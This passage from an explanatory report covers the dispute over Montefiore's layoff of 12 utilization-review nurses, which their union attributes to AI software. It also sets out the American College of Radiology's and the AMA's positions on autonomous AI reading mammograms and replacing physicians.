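There has been a similar dispute in the Bronx. In July 2026, Montefiore Medical Center, a private hospital outside Katz's system, laid off 12 nurses. The union says the hospital gave their work to AI. The nurses worked in utilization review, checking patients' records and showing insurers that the care was necessary. TechSpot's *New York hospital replaces 12 nurses with AI* (2026) reports that the software came from Datavant.

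The New York State Nurses Association had recently won a three-year contract with protections against AI, after a 41-day strike that began in January. One of the 12 said the nurses returned from the strike to find their workflows changed without explanation. The union contacted management, and about three months later all 12 received 45 days' notice. The union says this broke the contract.

Montefiore called the union's claims "inaccurate and misleading" and described the software as a nonclinical program that helps with paperwork. Marilyn Shuler, one of the nurses, said the job often involved complex discussions about medication and discharge plans. The two sides therefore disagree about whether the software does the nurses' job or only the simpler part of it. Katz and his critics have the same disagreement about AI and radiologists.

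The contract didn't prevent the layoffs, whether or not they violated it. Radiologists have more protection for now, because federal law requires a physician to read every mammogram. If Congress removed that requirement, Doctors Council would want contract language that defines in advance what counts as replacement, because "safeguards against AI" could mean anything from a duty to consult to a ban on layoffs.

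### Since the panel

By early December 2026, Katz did not appear to have publicly given the union the clarification it wanted. Coverage of his March proposal also mentions no pilot of autonomous reading, no purchase of software for it, and no request to state or federal regulators, though his hospitals could have taken some of these steps without announcing them.

The American College of Radiology (ACR) seems to have responded to Katz only indirectly, unlike Jack Brunner in Los Angeles. In a column for members, the ACR's new board chair mentioned "certain external CEO statements", which could refer to Katz, Dario Amodei or both. The chair doesn't expect AI to bring "the wholesale replacement of radiologists" in the near term, but concedes that demand for imaging will probably grow at least as fast as the workforce. The chair wants AI to take over clerical and low-value tasks while radiologists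 concentrate on judgement, accountability and communication.

The college had taken a firmer position years before Katz spoke. Ridley reports in *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI* that the college and the Radiological Society of North America asked the FDA to hold off on creating a path to market for autonomous AI in radiology, including software that identifies normal examinations. The two organisations argued that there was no research-based way to ensure such software would work across different hospitals. AITIC and the other trials have since strengthened the case for autonomous reading, but the threshold problems in London and Aberdeen suggest this objection still has force.

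At its 2026 annual meeting, the college's council approved its first practice parameter for imaging AI, with recommendations for choosing, testing and monitoring the software (ACR, 2026). In the draft sent to the council, the college defined a qualified user as a licensed physician who could do the same work without the AI. If the final version kept that definition, a hospital that let AI clear mammograms alone would depart from the profession's guidance. The college cautioned in the draft that the parameter doesn't set a legal standard of care. But it cited an Arizona case in which one judge wrote that such guidelines can help determine the standard, so a patient's lawyer might well show the document to a jury.

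The college also runs Assess-AI, a registry in which hospitals can compare how their AI performs with national figures. Its listed uses include brain bleeds and breast density, but not finding cancer on mammograms. Adding that use would help hospitals that use AI to assist radiologists, and could eventually help Katz show whether a filter is safe.

In a November interview, the AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, rejected the idea of AI as a substitute for doctors, though he didn't mention Katz. *What the AMA CEO Said About AI at the HLTH USA Conference* (Southwick, 2026) quotes him as saying that health systems look mainly at cost when they should look at patients' outcomes. Whyte also said that no physicians had told him they got more time with patients after their health system introduced AI tools, and that they "were just given other tasks". That is anecdotal, but it is a reason for radiologists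 to get any promise about saved time put in writing.
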